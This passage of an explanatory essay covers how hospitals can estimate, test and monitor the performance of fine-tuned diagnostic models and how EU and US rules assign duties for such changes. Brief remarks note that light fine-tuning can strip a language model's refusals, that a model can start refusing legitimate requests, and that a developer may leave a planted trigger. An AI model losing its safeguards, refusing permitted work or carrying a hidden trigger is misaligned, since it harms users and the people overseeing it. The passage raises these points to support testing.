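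*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool for estimating a model's performance. MOVAL can use a separate correction for each class, which helps because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. It also combines several measures of confidence. In classification tests with corrupted images and with skin photographs from other institutions, its accuracy estimates were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method.

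But the estimates of sensitivity were off by an average of 15.8 points, and those of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, by 24.1. One of the three classification tasks had 100 classes, which made it unusually hard. The average error for sensitivity was 9.5 points on a ten-class task and 3.1 when the model outlined parts of the heart in scans. The researchers used different combinations of methods for different tasks and measures, apparently choosing from those that did best, so a new user might get worse results.

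An invented example shows why sensitivity is much harder to estimate than accuracy. A model flags 100 of 1,000 patients and gives them an average 60% chance of pneumonia, which implies 60 true cases. It gives the other 900 patients an average chance of 2%, which implies 18 missed cases. The estimated accuracy is 94.2% and the estimated sensitivity is 60 out of 78, or 77%. If 4% of the unflagged patients are sick, the model has missed 36 cases instead of 18. Accuracy is then 92.4%, less than 2 points below the estimate, but sensitivity is only 62.5%, more than 14 points below.

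These methods can fail completely under concept shift. After a move to the mining town, a model could still assign a 70% probability of pneumonia to patients with the faint shadow, when only 30% of them have it. No correction fitted at the university hospital could reveal this error. Ouali and colleagues warned about this monitoring problem in 2020, and more recent methods have only partly solved it.

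Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can't guarantee safe deployment. They designed it for changes in scanners and imaging methods, and recommend using it when the patient populations are similar and each label keeps the same meaning. Strong disagreement between the confidence measures may indicate a more serious shift, in which case they recommend manual review or more labels.

Other methods also have to assume what kind of change has occurred. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) notes that the problem has no definite solution if there is no limit on how the target can differ from the source. Its method reweights the source data just enough to match selected statistics of the target, such as the average age. The paper reports 30% to 70% better estimates of target error than leading methods across several kinds of shift. However, matching the average age can't show whether a shadow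 means something different in a mining town.

A wrong assumption about the change can be worse than no adjustment. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Importance weighting, the reweighting method described earlier, assumes that the mix of customers has changed. Optimal transport pairs each new customer with an old one and uses the old customer's outcome, which assumes that only the recorded data have changed. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which combines recall and precision into a number from 0 to 1.

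| What changed | Assume performance is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A data fault recorded active customers as inactive | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only for the change it assumed. When both changes occurred together, assuming that performance had stayed the same was more accurate than either method.

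A hospital could face the same confusion if its records suddenly contained many blood tests with a value of zero. It needs to repair the computer link if that has failed, but it may need to retrain the model if its patients really have changed. Leest and colleagues propose copying both kinds of change onto old labelled data and measuring the model's performance on that data. This generally improved the performance estimates in tests with simulated faults, but it only works for faults that the hospital's systems can detect.

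A small labelled sample can also correct an estimate made from a large unlabelled one, an approach known as prediction-powered inference. Suppose a method estimates that a model's error rate is 7% on 10,000 unlabelled X-rays. On 400 labelled X-rays, the method estimates 6%, but the model's actual error rate is 9%. The estimate is 3 points too low on the labelled X-rays, so the hospital adds 3 points to the 7% and gets a corrected estimate of 10% for all patients.

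*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to recall, false-alarm rates and AUROC. The unlabelled data help more when the original estimates follow the true errors more closely. The approach can give more precise results from a small labelled sample, but the hospital still needs some labelled cases of any disease it wants to check.

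### Retesting old cases and other behaviours

A district hospital has good reason to test its adapted model on the university hospital's patients, even though it will never treat them, because their data may include diseases that are too rare in its own data to test the model on. If the university hospital has 200 confirmed cases of tuberculosis and the district hospital has one, the district hospital needs the university hospital's cases to find out whether fine-tuning has damaged the model's ability to recognise the disease.

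The original model should be run on the same test. If it finds 180 of the 200 cases and the adapted version finds 90, adaptation has halved the number detected. If both find 180, the adapted model can still recognise tuberculosis on images from the university's scanner, but the test doesn't show whether it can do so on images from the hospital's own scanner. Images the developer used for training would inflate both scores, so the comparison should use cases the developer held back from training.

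Language models need the same kind of before-and-after comparison for behaviours outside the new task. A hospital that tunes a model to summarise discharge letters could keep a fixed set of harmful requests, legitimate but alarming questions from doctors, and ordinary requests in other fields. Running it before and after each change would reveal whether the model had stopped refusing harmful requests or started refusing legitimate ones. However, if engineers train the model on these requests, it may score well only because it has memorised them.

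### Silent trials and monitoring

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients but doctors don't see its output. Staff can check whether images and test results reach the model on time, and how many alarms it would raise per day. They can also see whether it would have found cases that doctors missed or caught late. An alarm two hours after a doctor has ordered antibiotics does little good, even though it would count as correct in an accuracy test.

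Hiding the output also keeps the model's alarms from influencing the diagnoses used to judge it, as in the Boston sepsis study.

The drawback is that this takes time. If a hospital scans 50 patients a day and 2% of them have pneumonia, it sees about one case a day and would need more than six months to collect 200. If the model is good, some patients will miss its benefits in the meantime. The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if a researcher notices a hidden alarm for a patient who could still be treated.

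A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to alarms. Doctors may ignore them, or trust the model so much that they stop looking for cases it misses. Only a study of the model in actual use can measure this, ideally one that compares patients treated with and without the alarms.

The hospital has to keep measuring the model's performance after launch. If recall is normally 90% and the hospital sees 30 cases a month, it could investigate whenever the model misses seven or more cases in a month. That would happen by chance about once in three years. If recall fell to 70%, the hospital would detect the change within a month about 84% of the time. For a disease with one case a month, the same fall could go unnoticed for years.

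This calculation assumes that the hospital learns about every missed case, which is often untrue. Suppose 100 patients have pneumonia and the model flags 70 of them. Doctors test everyone it flags but only 10% of the others, so they find 3 of the 30 missed cases. The measured recall is 70 out of 73, or 96%, although the true recall is 70%.

If the hospital had chosen the 10% at random, it could count each of the 3 cases ten times and recover the correct figure. But doctors usually choose whom to test, and they may notice something that never enters the records, such as a patient's breathing. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examined several corrections for such missing labels. All became increasingly biased when an unrecorded factor affected both who received a label and the outcome. They also failed when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. Testing a small random sample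 of unflagged patients is therefore worth the expense, even if nearly all turn out to be healthy.

### When does the hospital become responsible in the EU?

The EU's AI Act assigns most duties to the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. An organisation that uses the system, called a deployer, has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions, arranging human oversight and monitoring the system. A model that diagnoses pneumonia would normally count as high-risk, because EU law requires an outside body to assess most diagnostic software.

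Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. The same applies if it changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

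Suppose the district hospital buys a pneumonia model and fine-tunes it. If the seller planned for this training and included it in the original assessment, the hospital probably remains a deployer. If the seller did not plan for it and the training changes the model's accuracy, the hospital could become the provider. It would need to manage risks, document the system, have it assessed, and monitor it after launch. The seller would no longer be the provider of that version, but Article 25 would generally still require it to cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access. This cooperation could help the hospital obtain old tuberculosis cases or results for testing, although the Act doesn't specifically guarantee access to patient data.

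The boundary is unclear for small changes. Moving the decision threshold changes no weights, but it can double the number of missed cases. If the instructions let the hospital choose a threshold within certain limits, doing so is presumably normal use. A threshold outside those limits could affect patients more than a modest round of fine-tuning would.

The hospital has more time to prepare than the original law allowed. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which would normally include a diagnostic model.

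A separate set of duties covers general-purpose models, such as large language models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies such a model counts as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the additional training data.

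A hospital is very unlikely to reach that threshold. Suppose the developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and the hospital fine-tunes it on 100,000 discharge letters of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. If each token takes about the same amount of computing, the hospital uses 0.002% of the computing the developer used. To reach a third, it would need to train on 5 trillion tokens.

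The computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much harm the modification can do, since very little fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals. A hospital that used the model only to summarise letters might therefore weaken the model's safety training without taking on a provider's duties under either set of rules. If it turned the model into a diagnostic tool, it could become the provider of a high-risk system however little computing power it used.

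### Approving changes in advance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, which allow a manufacturer to make specified changes later without a new submission.

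The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 recommends three parts for such a plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. The changes can apply to all users or to a particular site, but they must not alter the device's intended use. The manufacturer should not release a version that fails the tests in the plan.

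Ideally, the district hospital's purchased model would have an approved plan that covers local fine-tuning. The plan might require a recall of at least 90% on 200 local pneumonia cases not used in training, and no significant fall in recall for tuberculosis on the manufacturer's own test set. If the adapted version passed, the hospital could use it without a new FDA review, and the manufacturer would remain responsible for carrying out the plan.

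If the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own, outside any plan, its regulatory duties are less certain. Someone who significantly changes a finished device can take on a manufacturer's duties, but the FDA generally does not regulate how doctors practise medicine, and hospitals have long adjusted tools for their own patients. The hospital's duties may depend on how large the change is and whether it supplies the modified model to others.

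The EU and US systems both make planned changes easier than unplanned ones. The EU rules are clearer about when responsibility moves to the hospital, while the US plans give more detail about the tests that should come before a change. Neither sets a universal minimum number of local cases, so a hospital could follow an approved procedure and still have too few cases of a rare disease to notice a drop in performance.

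### Should the developer or the adapter carry the duties?

Some people want most duties to stay with the original developer. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, argued in a 2023 policy brief that developers of general-purpose models should not be able to pass on their responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. The developer knows how it trained the model, usually has more money and specialists than its customers, and can correct a fault once instead of leaving every customer to find it. A small hospital has little chance of discovering a planted trigger or a bias that never shows up in its own images.

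Others want the rules to focus on whoever uses a model for a particular purpose. *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) argues for rules aimed at specific high-risk applications rather than at the pretrained model. The adapter chooses the purpose, the data and the threshold, and has access to the patients. A developer can't test for every use, and if it were liable for all of them, it might stop releasing models that others can adapt.

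Putting every duty on the adapter could also discourage useful changes like those in Portsmouth, where the adapted networks missed far fewer COVID-19 patients than the unchanged ones. A hospital that uses a purchased model as supplied remains a deployer, even if the model suits its patients badly. If fine-tuning would make the hospital a provider, it might keep using a poorly suited model unchanged to avoid the paperwork.

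It seems most sensible to assign each check to whoever can do it. The developer can retest rare diseases and general behaviours and tell customers about known faults. The hospital can test local patients, run the silent trial and monitor the results. The duty to cooperate in Article 25 and the FDA's change plans both allow this division, but a contract would still need to settle who pays for the labels and who has to stop the model if recall falls.

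Hospitals that adapt the same model could also pool their test cases. Twenty hospitals with 10 tuberculosis cases each would have 200 between them, enough for the 90% test described above. But each hospital's fine-tuned version is a different model, so the pooled result would measure how well the adaptation procedure works on average, and one hospital's version could still miss most of its 10 cases.
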